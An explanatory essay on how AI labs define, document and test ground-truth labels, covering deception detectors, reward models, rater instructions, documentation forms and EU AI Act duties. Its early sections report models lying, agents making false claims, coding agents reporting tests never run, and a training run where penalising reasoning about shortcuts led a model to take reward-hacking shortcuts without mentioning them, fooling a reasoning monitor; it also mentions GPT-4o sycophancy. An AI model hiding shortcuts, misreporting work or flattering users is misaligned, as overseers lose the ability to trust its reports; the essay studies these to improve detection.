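Smith and colleagues discuss detecting known falsehoods instead of deception, which avoids having to establish intent. This is probably the easiest target to label, but researchers still have to establish belief and decide whether fiction counts. It also leaves out misleading statements that are true, like the one about the heater's safety test, and can include falsehoods that the model makes little effort to hide. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer, possibly knowingly, to a user who claimed to be making a weapon, then wrote in the same reply that it was trying to disrupt the plan.

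Researchers could instead train a model to hold a particular false belief and then to lie about it. They would still need to check that the training had produced the belief, which again requires a way to determine what a model believes. Training a model to lie might also teach it only to give certain responses automatically.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that both talk and act, because an action can contradict a statement. Even then, an agent's behaviour may have many explanations, and ruling them out takes careful work.

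### Labels from a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for the models of 2025. But a test set built this way contains only deception that the model wrote about, so researchers can't use it to check whether a detector would work on other deception.

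The study of agents in *Trilemma* shows how misleading it can be to count only acknowledged lies. Adding an instruction to be honest only reduced the number of agents that made false claims from 30 to 28, but the number whose reasoning acknowledged that the claim was false fell from 21 to 12. A researcher using only the second count would have reported that the instruction nearly halved lying. Some of the false claims that weren't acknowledged may have been honest mistakes, which this label can't distinguish from unacknowledged lies.

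Training can widen the gap between what models do and what they write. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released. The run included a penalty intended to discourage shortcuts, which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended, but the penalty applied to what the model wrote about them. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

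If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. A monitor that labelled shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so the model would have seemed to improve.

### Are imperfect labels good enough?

There is a reasonable case for using detectors without waiting for perfect labels. Goldowsky-Dill's probe was trained on sentences about whales and still detected a model concealing insider trading. Machine-learning models often generalise from simple examples to harder ones. Smith and colleagues accept that deception detectors might too, but object that nobody can check this without trustworthy examples of the harder kind. The insider-trading test doesn't fully answer this objection, because the model was playing a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

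Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on each of their ten test sets, and nine of these reached AUCs of at least 0.993 on held-out examples. A model's activations therefore contain enough information to predict the labels in almost all of these sets. This makes the choice of label more important, because a probe can predict labels almost perfectly even when they are based on a poor definition.

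The harm from a poor definition depends on where developers use the detector. Suppose a detector flags nine in ten deceptive replies but also half of all fiction. On a general chatbot that writes 500 pieces of fiction and 10 deceptive replies a day, the detector flags 259 replies, of which 9 are deceptive. On a coding service that writes 10 deceptive replies a day and no fiction, it flags 9 replies, all of them deceptive.

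Even a crude detector can help staff decide what to read, because they can investigate the replies it flags. A lack of flags is much weaker evidence that a model is honest. If staff check only the flagged replies, they won't learn what the detector missed.

Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a detector for that. Smith and colleagues also think a specific, observable behaviour is easier to target than deception in general. For example, a developer could look for coding agents that report passing tests they never ran. The developer could check an agent's log to see whether it ran the tests, and would want to catch a false report even without knowing whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

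## What should a lab record about its ground truth?

Suppose the developer of that detector for coding agents changes jobs and leaves behind a file of transcripts, each marked 1 or 0. A colleague can't tell whether a 1 means the agent never ran the tests or ran them and misreported the result. The colleague also can't tell whether a person or a script assigned the marks, or whether anyone dropped transcripts with incomplete logs. These details affect what a detector trained on the file will flag, and the developer could have recorded them in a page or two.

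### What the labels alone don't show

A useful record starts with the construct and the decision the model will inform, because the same label can suit one purpose and not another. For example, next year's cost was a good label for an insurer's budget but a bad one for choosing patients. The record then gives the operational definition, including the rule for awkward cases. "Confirmed by a panel of eight pathologists" accurately describes the German melanoma labels but omits that one senior pathologist's opinion settled 72 of them.

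A lab should record what kind of people judged and whether they were standing in for the designers, giving evidence, or deciding with authority. It should also record the exact instructions and their dates, because wording can change labels and projects often revise it along the way, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. If a language model did the judging, the lab should record its prompt and version.

How the items were produced also matters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction but measured different preferences, because their replies varied in different ways. Processing can have a similar effect. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of public MRI datasets whose creators had processed the scans in undocumented ways that made the task easier. Performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

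Developers should also record how they resolved disagreements and what they discarded. Readers will interpret the high agreement in HelpSteer2 differently if they know about the filtering. Finally, developers should record the alternatives they rejected and the limits they know about. These entries are the hardest to write because developers have to think about labels they never collected.

### Four existing forms

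Several published forms already cover parts of what a lab should record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is modelled on the sheets that describe how electronic components behave. Its questions thoroughly cover a dataset's purpose, sampling and unsuitable uses, but cover labels much less. The main question about labels is whether each example has one, with a request to describe it if so. The makers of the hospital algorithm could have answered "the patient's total cost in the following year" and truthfully reported no errors.

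Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet isn't meant to demonstrate construct validity (that the data measure what they are supposed to measure), though it may contain enough information to show a lack of it. They also ask whether the creators saved the raw data. If the mushroom dataset's compilers had kept the guide's three classes, for example, a toxicologist could still separate the poisonous species from the unknown ones.

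*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides a form that concentrates on the raters. It asks for the precise instructions, how the developer chose their wording, which perspectives the developer sought or screened out, and how individual answers became final labels. The paper includes a completed form for an imaginary project that labels 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The project team tries several wordings in small pilots and keeps the one that raters find least confusing.

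The completed form lets readers criticise the project. The team tells raters that it wants their personal judgement, but it excludes anyone who doesn't call certain tweets toxic, because it has decided that those tweets are unambiguous. So the raters are partly giving their own views and partly matching the designers'. Raters can also find a question clear and still understand it differently from the team, so the least confusing question isn't necessarily the best one. The pilots could have shown how much the labels changed with the wording, but the form has no question about that.

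*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a form for documenting systems that keep changing after release. Designers list the measures in the reward and explain why they chose them and how they scaled and combined them. They also list the measures they watch but leave out of the reward, known failures, and the events that would trigger a review, and they keep a log of changes. A Reward Report on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have had a line for the weight of the thumbs signal and another for measures outside the reward. Sycophancy would have been missing from the second line, because OpenAI's release tests didn't measure it.

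Medicine has the strictest reporting rules on the choice of label. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process behind STARD-AI, a set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic software, according to Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The checklist calls for a description of the reference standard detailed enough for someone else to repeat it, and for the reason it was chosen if alternatives exist. Researchers also have to report how they handled unclear results and whether the people applying the reference standard could see the software's answer. AI labs should copy that last item, because a rater who has already seen a model's verdict on a reply may go along with it.

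| Entry in the record | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets | Reward Reports | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact instructions to raters | No | Yes | No | Only as part of the reference standard |
| Who judged | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Where the items came from | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Disagreement or unclear cases | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Why this definition and not another | No | Only the wording | Only the choice of measures | Yes |
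| Later changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A lab could cover nearly every row by combining CrowdWorkSheets with the STARD-AI items on the reference standard, then adding a log of changes. The resulting record would still lack an account of how the results might have differed under a definition the lab rejected. Högberg and colleagues want dataset creators to add this account to their datasheets, along with the conditions a new setting must meet before anyone reuses the labels there. They also want the checklists for submitting and reviewing papers to include reflection on the ground truth.

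Balagopalan and colleagues make a narrower request that is easier to check. They want developers to disclose the questions they put to raters and state which rule-enforcing uses the labels suit. If a model was trained on feature labels, such as "large dog", its documentation should warn that it may do worse at judging violations. Developers should also disclose the kind of labels in the test set, because a dog classifier that scores well against feature labels may still flag too many tenants for violations. The researchers found little voluntary disclosure of this kind, and they think regulation may be necessary because cheap, ready-made labels are tempting.

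### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards this. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for labelling training, validation and test data, and for forming assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". That phrase describes the step from a construct to a proxy well. The provider of a European tool like the hospital algorithm would have to state and address the assumption that spending represents need.

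Article 10 doesn't require providers to compare their definition of ground truth with another one. It does require data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but nobody can identify errors until the definition is fixed. The dermatologists' votes in Hekler's study, for example, were full of errors under one definition and had none under another.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their labelling procedures in a technical file. The file is for regulators and the bodies that assess products, so patients and job applicants won't normally see it.

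None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to a skin-cancer classifier. Content moderation isn't among the listed areas, so Article 10 usually won't cover a chatbot's safety classifier or reward model.

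Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models, and the postponement doesn't affect those rules. Providers have to keep technical documentation, and *Annex XI* of the Act makes its contents depend on "the size and risk profile of the model". The annex, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes the main design choices, their rationale and assumptions, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A conscientious provider would describe its reward signals and rater instructions under those headings. But the annex doesn't mention either, so another provider might write only "helpful and harmless responses".

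Regulators also receive this documentation on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a different set of information under *Annex XII*. All providers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. Knowing where a model's training text came from is useful to an author worried about copyright, but not to someone who wants to know why the model refuses a question about contraception.

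### What labs tell the public

Some labs publish a specification of how their models should behave, which helps define the construct. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so outsiders could point out in April 2025 that GPT-4o wasn't behaving as OpenAI said it should. But the specification doesn't show how raters or automatic graders turned that aim into labels, and a company can call for honesty in its specification while still training on clicks.

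OpenAI's later account of the episode was more informative because it identified the thumbs signal. But it didn't include any weights or a figure for how often users' clicks favoured flattering replies, so an outside assessor can't judge whether OpenAI needed to give the signal a smaller weight or use a different one.

Anthropic released many of the comparisons behind its 2022 assistant, along with much of its guidance to raters. Few labs have been as open, and much of the research in earlier sections depends on that release. But each published comparison includes only a chosen and a rejected conversation, not the rater's identity, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell which comparisons came from raters who received the later message about factual mistakes.

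The most revealing document about Meta's labels was a leaked set of content standards that Reuters reported on, which comes far closer to an operational definition than a statement of values does. Meta was more open about an earlier project, the chatbot BlenderBot 3. It had released the chatbot's language model, along with model cards (short published descriptions of a model), before Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report about the chatbot. They still corresponded with the chatbot's designers to put the report together. Among other things, they asked how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make the designers take it offline.

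An outsider assessing a current reward model or safety classifier from any of the three companies would want three things that a behaviour specification doesn't contain: the instructions raters had when they made the labels, the number of items the company discarded and why, and the weight of each signal.

### A specimen record

The following record is for an invented classifier that checks a general chatbot's replies for harmful medical advice. All the numbers are invented too.

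| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Block a reply before the user sees it. Not for judging advice between clinicians. |
| Construct | Advice that would seriously injure an ordinary adult who followed it. |
| Question to raters (version 2) | "If an adult with no medical training followed this reply, would they probably need hospital treatment as a result?" Answers: yes, no, depends on the patient. |
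| Earlier version | Version 1 asked "Is this advice unsafe?" for the first 2,000 replies. Raters counted minor side effects, so the team had these replies relabelled under version 2. It kept both sets of labels. |
| Raters and role | 24 pharmacists and 12 doctors, three per reply, giving evidence about medical risk. The company chose hospital treatment as the cutoff. |
| Source of the replies | 8,000 from the company's chatbot; 4,000 from a model that the team told to give dangerous advice. |
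| Rule | Two votes out of three decide. |
| Votes | All yes: 2,400. Two yes, one no: 600. One yes, two no: 900. All no: 7,800. |
| Discarded | 300 replies for which any rater chose "depends on the patient". |
| Rejected alternatives | One "yes" is enough: rejected because it blocked too much ordinary advice about painkillers. Any departure from clinical guidelines: rejected because many departures are harmless. |
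| Known limits | English only. Raters saw single replies without the conversation. Few replies about children or pregnancy. |
| Review | After any change to the question, or if complaints about blocked replies double. |

The line about discarded replies may be the most important one. In an earlier example, a user who missed a blood pressure tablet asks whether to take two today. "Yes" could be safe advice with one drug and dangerous with another, so a careful pharmacist would choose "depends on the patient" and the team would drop the reply. The classifier would then be neither trained nor tested on such cases. A company could accurately announce that three clinicians had judged each of 12,000 replies, and readers would have no reason to suspect that these cases were missing.

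The votes are useful to anyone with a different tolerance for risk. Under the two-vote rule, 3,000 of the 11,700 remaining replies count as harmful, or 26%. Under a one-vote rule, 3,900 would, or 33%. A hospital that wanted a more cautious filter could ask the company to retrain the classifier under the one-vote rule without hiring new raters. The hospital should worry more about the source of the replies, because if most of the harmful examples came from the model that the team told to be dangerous, the classifier may have learned to recognise that model's style.

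The table has no test results. It should have some, including the classifier's scores under at least one of the definitions the team rejected.

### Cost and unread paperwork

Documentation takes time, and Gebru and colleagues accept that it always will. Högberg and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the work is necessary for a ground truth to be meaningful and reliable. That is true of important datasets but not of every dataset, because a large lab may create hundreds of sets of labels a year, many for experiments that nobody will look at again. A full record makes sense for labels used to train a released model, build a safety classifier or decide whether a model is ready for release. For the rest, the instructions and the raw votes would be enough.

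The effort of keeping a record depends more on when the lab writes it than on how long it is. The team behind the specimen had to write the question, choose the raters and pick a voting rule anyway, so recording these choices as it made them would have taken little extra work. Reconstructing them two years later could be slow or, as with the mushrooms, impossible. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all their questions before collecting any data, partly because a team that can't answer one may still have time to change its plans.

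Some evidence supports the complaint that nobody reads such forms. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, from the European Society of Radiology, summarises a review of 118 papers and their use of CLAIM, a checklist for research on AI in medical imaging. Only 12 papers supplied a completed copy, while 70 merely mentioned following the checklist in some way. The reviewers checked the claims item by item and confirmed an average of 81%. Completed forms can also give little detail. One copy of the STARD-AI checklist cites the same paragraph of the study's paper for who annotated the data, what the reference standard was and why it was chosen.

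This argument works better against checklists than against records. A checklist entry such as "Reference standard: see Methods, paragraph 2" points a reviewer to another passage, which a hurried reviewer may not read. A record such as "All yes: 2,400" makes a claim that someone with the data can show to be false. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers for a similar reason. They also spread the legal and ethical questions through the form after noticing that product teams tended to avoid them when they were grouped in one section.

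The lab's own staff need the record, even if no outsider ever reads it. Someone will eventually ask why the classifier lets through advice about doubling a dose, and the record lets them find the answer in a few minutes. Otherwise, an engineer may spend weeks adjusting a model that is accurately reproducing its labels.

### Secrets, evasion and a middle course

Companies have more reason to worry about publishing these records than about keeping them. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet could reveal proprietary information or create legal risks. Good rater instructions take months to develop, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. But a company that shows its instructions to hundreds of contractors can't count on keeping them secret, and instructions from both xAI and Meta have leaked.

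Publication could also help people evade a classifier. Someone who read the specimen would learn that the classifier has no training on advice that depends on the patient, and could steer the chatbot towards such advice. A lab has good reason to withhold that line from the public until it has fixed the gap. It has much less reason to withhold the question about hospital treatment, because the question helps an attacker only a little, and users and doctors need it to argue that the company has set the cutoff in the wrong place. The examples should usually stay private, since models can memorise a published test, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

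A lab can publish a short record and show the full one to outside evaluators who agree to keep the details confidential. The evaluators would need every version of the instructions, the weights on any reward signals, and a sample of items with each rater's vote, including discarded items. They would also need permission to say publicly whether the short record is accurate and which entries the lab refused to show them. Otherwise the lab could advertise an outside review that covered only the parts it was comfortable showing.

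Confidential review works well for facts about the labels. An evaluator can check that the raters were pharmacists, or that the team discarded 300 replies and not 3,000. But an evaluator has no more authority than the company to decide how much risk a chatbot's users should be free to take, and a private review leaves those users out. The value choices in the record should therefore be public even when the data can't be. For the invented classifier, the company would publish the question, the cutoff and the voting rule, and keep the 12,000 replies private.

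## How can a lab test whether its definition matters?

In the invented medical-advice example, the team rejected two other definitions of harmful advice, but it can't tell from its record what either would have changed. It could find out with a series of tests, the quickest of which take a few days and the slowest of which can take years. It therefore makes sense to start at the top of this table and go only as far as the decision requires.

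| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel a sample under a rival definition | How many labels depend on the definition, and on which topics | Whether a trained model would change |
| Give the same raters the same items again | Answers that change although the definition hasn't | A rater who misreads the question in the same way each time |
| Have an independent panel relabel the sample | Habits that the original raters share | Which group is right |
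| Train a model under each definition and test it under both | Whether the difference survives training | Which definition is better |
| Compare the labels with later outcomes | Whether the labels predict what the lab cares about | Anything without an observable outcome |

### 140 flips in 1,000

Suppose a lab's raters have compared 1,000 pairs of replies under the instruction "choose the more helpful reply". The lab then asks them to compare the same pairs under a different instruction, "choose the reply a careful expert would give", and 140 choices flip, a flip rate of 14%. The standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 11.8% to 16.2%.

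That interval accounts for chance in which pairs the lab sampled. It doesn't show how many choices would have flipped if the lab had asked the original question again, possibly all 140. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared 75 pairs of chatbot replies and compared them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated 73.9% of their initially strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. Models are inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two language models acting as judges changed about 14% of their verdicts when the researchers ran them again, which is the flip rate in our example.

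The lab therefore needs a baseline. Suppose it repeats the original instruction on another 1,000 pairs of the same kind, with the same raters and the same delay, and 90 choices flip. The rival instruction then added 5 percentage points to the flip rate, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 7.8. If 130 choices had flipped in the repeat, the difference would have been 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4, and the lab would have no good evidence that the new wording affected the raters' choices. The baseline has to be about as large as the main sample. With only 75 pairs, if 32% of choices flipped, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 43%.

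The 5 points slightly understate the effect, because ordinary inconsistency also flips some changed answers back. If inconsistency is the same for every pair, the formula for randomly flipped labels applies, with s as the share of pairs whose settled answer really changed:

(1 − 2 × 0.09)s + 0.09 = 0.14

which gives s = 6.1%. But inconsistency is rarely so even. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judges never changed their verdicts on many of the 29 questions and came close to tossing a coin on others. It is safer to compare the two flip rates topic by topic.

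Reiter and colleagues recommend that a lab compare at least two defensible task designs, with the items and the model held fixed. Repeating only one design can give false reassurance. When they had the same model label the same tweets three times under one design, the median kappa was 0.91, but it fell to 0.76 when they changed the design. With 3,000 tweets and one fixed design, the sampling error in the share of offensive tweets is 1.5 points either way. Including the choice of design and model widens the margin to 12.8 points, and collecting more tweets would reduce only the sampling error. The models' stated confidence didn't help much, because it matched the consistency of their own labels far better than their agreement with people. Merely asking for it also raised the share of tweets they labeled offensive by 2.3 points.

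### Where the flips fall

The total number of flipped labels is a poor predictor of their effect on a trained model. Suppose the more cautious of two replies wins 70% of comparisons on every topic, which gives it a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.85 points. If 14% of all labels flip at random, the cautious reply still wins 64% of the time and its lead falls to 0.59, so the reward model still scores it higher on every topic.

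Now suppose only 40 labels flip, all from the cautious reply to the blunt one and all among the 100 comparisons about medication. On that topic, the cautious reply's wins fall from 70 to 30, and its lead of 0.85 becomes a deficit of 0.85. The overall flip rate is only 4%, but a chatbot trained on these labels would learn to give blunt replies about medication.

Research on real and simulated preferences fits this pattern. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were randomly changed, and the results still followed the same trend as with clean labels, only a little less tightly. By contrast, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes that most affected the chatbot rankings on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. Removing 0.003% of all votes changed which model ranked first. This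 was a deliberate worst case, and rankings are most fragile when the leaders are nearly tied. The study also didn't test a trained reward model, for which the closest evidence is still the thousand reversed votes on refusals.

A lab also can't count on software to correct flipped labels afterwards. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that detects and discounts them. It works very well when the flipped choice was clear-cut, but the paper concludes that no method can undo flips on close calls. A new instruction probably flips close calls most often.

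Before looking at the total, the lab should sort its 140 flips by topic and direction. If the flips split evenly between the two directions on every topic, they look like inconsistency. If 130 favoured the blunter reply, the instruction has changed what "better" means, and the kind of feature analysis Movva's team used could help find what those pairs have in common.

### Fifty knees and a second panel

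Relabelling by the same raters can't reveal a habit they all share, so the lab needs labels from other people. A study of knee X-rays shows how much a second opinion can change a conclusion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people recognise arthritis. The researchers recruited 68 Hungarian high-school students, of whom 51 finished. Each student judged the same 50 X-rays in two sessions at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI assistant. The researchers randomised the order of the sessions. In the assisted session, students gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with a heatmap, and then gave a final answer.

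The images and their Kellgren–Lawrence grades came from a public repository. Half had grade 0 (healthy) and half had grades 2 to 4 (arthritis). The researchers left out grade 1 (doubtful). They had trained the AI on other images from the repository. They picked the 50 test images so that the AI would be right on exactly 35, because they wanted to see what students did with its mistakes.

A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers, and met to settle their disagreements. They graded 23 of the 50 knees as doubtful. Of the 25 labelled healthy in the repository, they confirmed only six as healthy, graded 14 as doubtful and found arthritis in five. Of the 25 labelled as having arthritis, they graded nine as doubtful and none as healthy.

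| Students' answers scored against | Images | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio for a correct answer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.40) |
| Panel, doubtful knees left out | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | 50 | – | – | 1.02, not significant |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as arthritis | 50 | – | – | 1.11, not significant |

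(An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The brackets hold 95% intervals.)

A researcher with only the repository labels would have reported a clear benefit. Against the panel's labels, the benefit was small and uneven. The main analysis found no significant effect, although two secondary analyses of the 27 clear images found a slight one. With healthy and arthritic knees weighted equally, the gain on those images was 4.6 points, nearly as large as with the repository labels, but the half from healthy knees depends on six X-rays.

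Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the doubtful knees changed more than the labels. On the same 27 images, the old repository labels gave an odds ratio of 1.14, which was not significant either. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 doubtful images. On those, students who saw the AI's verdict changed 116 answers from wrong to right by the repository's labels and only 26 from right to wrong. An AI trained on the repository had steered students towards the repository's answers on knees that the panel couldn't classify. The last two rows are the fairest test of relabelling alone because they keep all 50 images, and neither shows a significant benefit.

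The rule for doubtful knees also affected what kind of mistake the AI seemed to cause, even though the students did nothing differently. When the researchers left those knees out, every AI error that a student accepted was a missed case of arthritis. When they counted doubtful knees as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors were false alarms.

### Why trust the second panel?

Baltay and colleagues call the panel's verdicts the "Platinum Standard", which overstates how far they can be trusted. Before the meeting, the panel's three members agreed only slightly on the five grades (kappa 0.18) and not much more on healthy versus arthritic (0.38). Only one of them was a fully qualified radiologist. They gave higher grades than the repository on average, so they may simply have been stricter. After discussion, they sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets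 of initial grades. The researchers acknowledge all of this and say the study doesn't show which standard is closer to the truth.

The panel deserves more trust for testing the AI's usefulness, because its members had no connection with the labels that trained the AI. Students therefore couldn't score well against the panel merely by copying what the AI had learned from the repository. But this independence isn't evidence that the panel is better at recognising arthritis. Evidence of that would have to come from more readers, or from later X-rays showing which of the doubtful knees got worse.

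A lab can run into the same problem with language models. If it trains a model on its raters' labels, gives the model to new raters as an aid, and scores the new raters against the original group's labels, the aid will look helpful even where it only leads them to copy that group's habits.

### Does the difference survive training?

Labels can differ more than the models trained on them do, as happened with Kern's five task layouts. To see whether its definition changes the model, the lab has to train a model under each definition and fill in a cross-definition table like the one for skin lesions. It should train each model several times from different random starting points to measure how much models differ by chance. If two models trained on identical labels disagree about 5% of items, a 6% disagreement between models trained under different definitions is weak evidence that the definition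 matters.

If each model does best on its own labels, as with the skin lesions, the results don't show which definition is better. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared image models trained on a dataset's original labels with models trained on a corrected version. Most did best on the labels they had trained on, but some that trained on the corrected labels did better on both sets. That second result is what one would expect if the new labels were cleaner versions of the old ones and not a different target. According to the paper, an independent test would need a third set of labels or another task.

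Accuracy also doesn't show which people or items would be classified differently under another definition. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) propose counting them. For a programme with a fixed number of places, they calculate what share of the people selected by one model would lose their place under another that is nearly as good. Using the health data that Obermeyer's team released, they found that switching between reasonable targets can move more people in and out of the programme than switching between nearly equal models of a single target. A lab that spends much more time choosing a model architecture than choosing a label may therefore be putting its effort in the wrong place.

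### Waiting for outcomes

A lab can sometimes use later events to choose between definitions. It could check whether projects later reversed the code changes that its raters approved, or ask users after a month whether they regret following a piece of advice. This is slow, but the lab can save effort by following up only the items on which the definitions disagree. If two definitions give the same label to 940 items out of 1,000, the lab can follow up just the other 60, because the outcomes of the 940 can't show which definition is better.

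The remaining 60 may not be enough. If the outcome matched one definition in 38 of them, that definition's success rate would be 63%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 76%, which is weak evidence to justify rebuilding a classifier. The outcome is also a label that somebody has to define. Users may regret good advice because they had bad luck, and no later event can show whether a joke was offensive.

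### Looking for gaps in the written policy

A lab that trains from a written specification can look for weak points before it pays any raters. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this with requests that force a choice between two good principles. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user about to face a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing "will definitely save us 50% on IT costs". Complying conflicts with what is good for the business. The researchers then added versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other, and ended up with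 more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 6 (strongly favouring a value) to 0 (strongly opposing it), and scored every model's reply on it. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the results for the two values. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

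To connect disagreement with the text of a policy, the researchers used OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, judged by majority vote whether replies from five OpenAI models (including o3) complied with it. A reply was flagged if it broke the specification or if its compliance was ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five replies flagged | All five flagged |
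|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those where the twelve models disagreed strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is interesting because one might expect five very different answers to include at least one that is acceptable. If none is, the specification may contain incompatible requirements. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the instruction to assume that users mean well. They also found gaps in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed all the replies because nothing in the specification ranked one above another.

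Disagreement between models can point to a fault in the specification, but it doesn't prove one. All five replies failed in only about 5% of even the most promising scenarios, and the cause in those cases might have been a weakness that OpenAI's models share rather than the specification. Models can also agree and still violate the specification. For example, all five declined to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers read as a violation of the principle that no topic is off limits.

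The judges also differed on what counted as compliant, and their overall agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. For example, a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged the reply compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

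For a lab, the most practical result of such a test is a list of items worth relabelling. Each disagreement between judges also gives the lab a rival definition to consider. For example, one judge may take "accurate" to mean that nothing stated is false, while another takes it to mean that nothing important is missing.

### Could tired or distressed raters shift the labels?

Raters can also start applying a definition differently while its wording stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate the user over replies that steer the user towards help. They propose an audit framework but haven't measured this effect, and they call their numbers illustrative. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content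 moderators rather than people who compare chatbot replies.

Their arithmetic does explain why the effect, if it exists, would be hard to notice. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. That reply's overall share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, say from 50% to 53%, however many labels the lab collects. An ideal reward model then scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. Ideal reinforcement learning against that reward model multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't expose this, because the same raters supplied those labels.

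The proposed audit looks for traces in finished models. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measures features such as how early a reply validates the user and how soon it suggests help. If the hypothesis is right, these features should stand out on the distressing prompts and not on the neutral ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to try the measures on three training stages of one open model. They say a positive result would show only that the measures work, since a company might have made its chatbot warm on purpose.

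A lab can test this more easily than an outsider because it knows who made each rating and when. It could show raters the same pairs of responses at the beginning and end of a shift, or before and after a batch of disturbing prompts, and check whether those who change their choice tend to switch to the more comforting response. This would take few ratings beyond the repeats the lab needs anyway.

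### Who should choose the rival definition?

A lab can rig all of these tests by choosing which rival definition to compare with its own. A rival that differs only in trivial wording will make the labels look robust, and an absurd one will make the lab's own definition look good. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) warns about a similar trick in fairness testing, where someone can make a discriminatory model look fair just by changing how they evaluate it. Automation makes this kind of rigging easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data and reached meaningfully different conclusions through defensible analyses, so anyone could keep running them until they got the answer they wanted.

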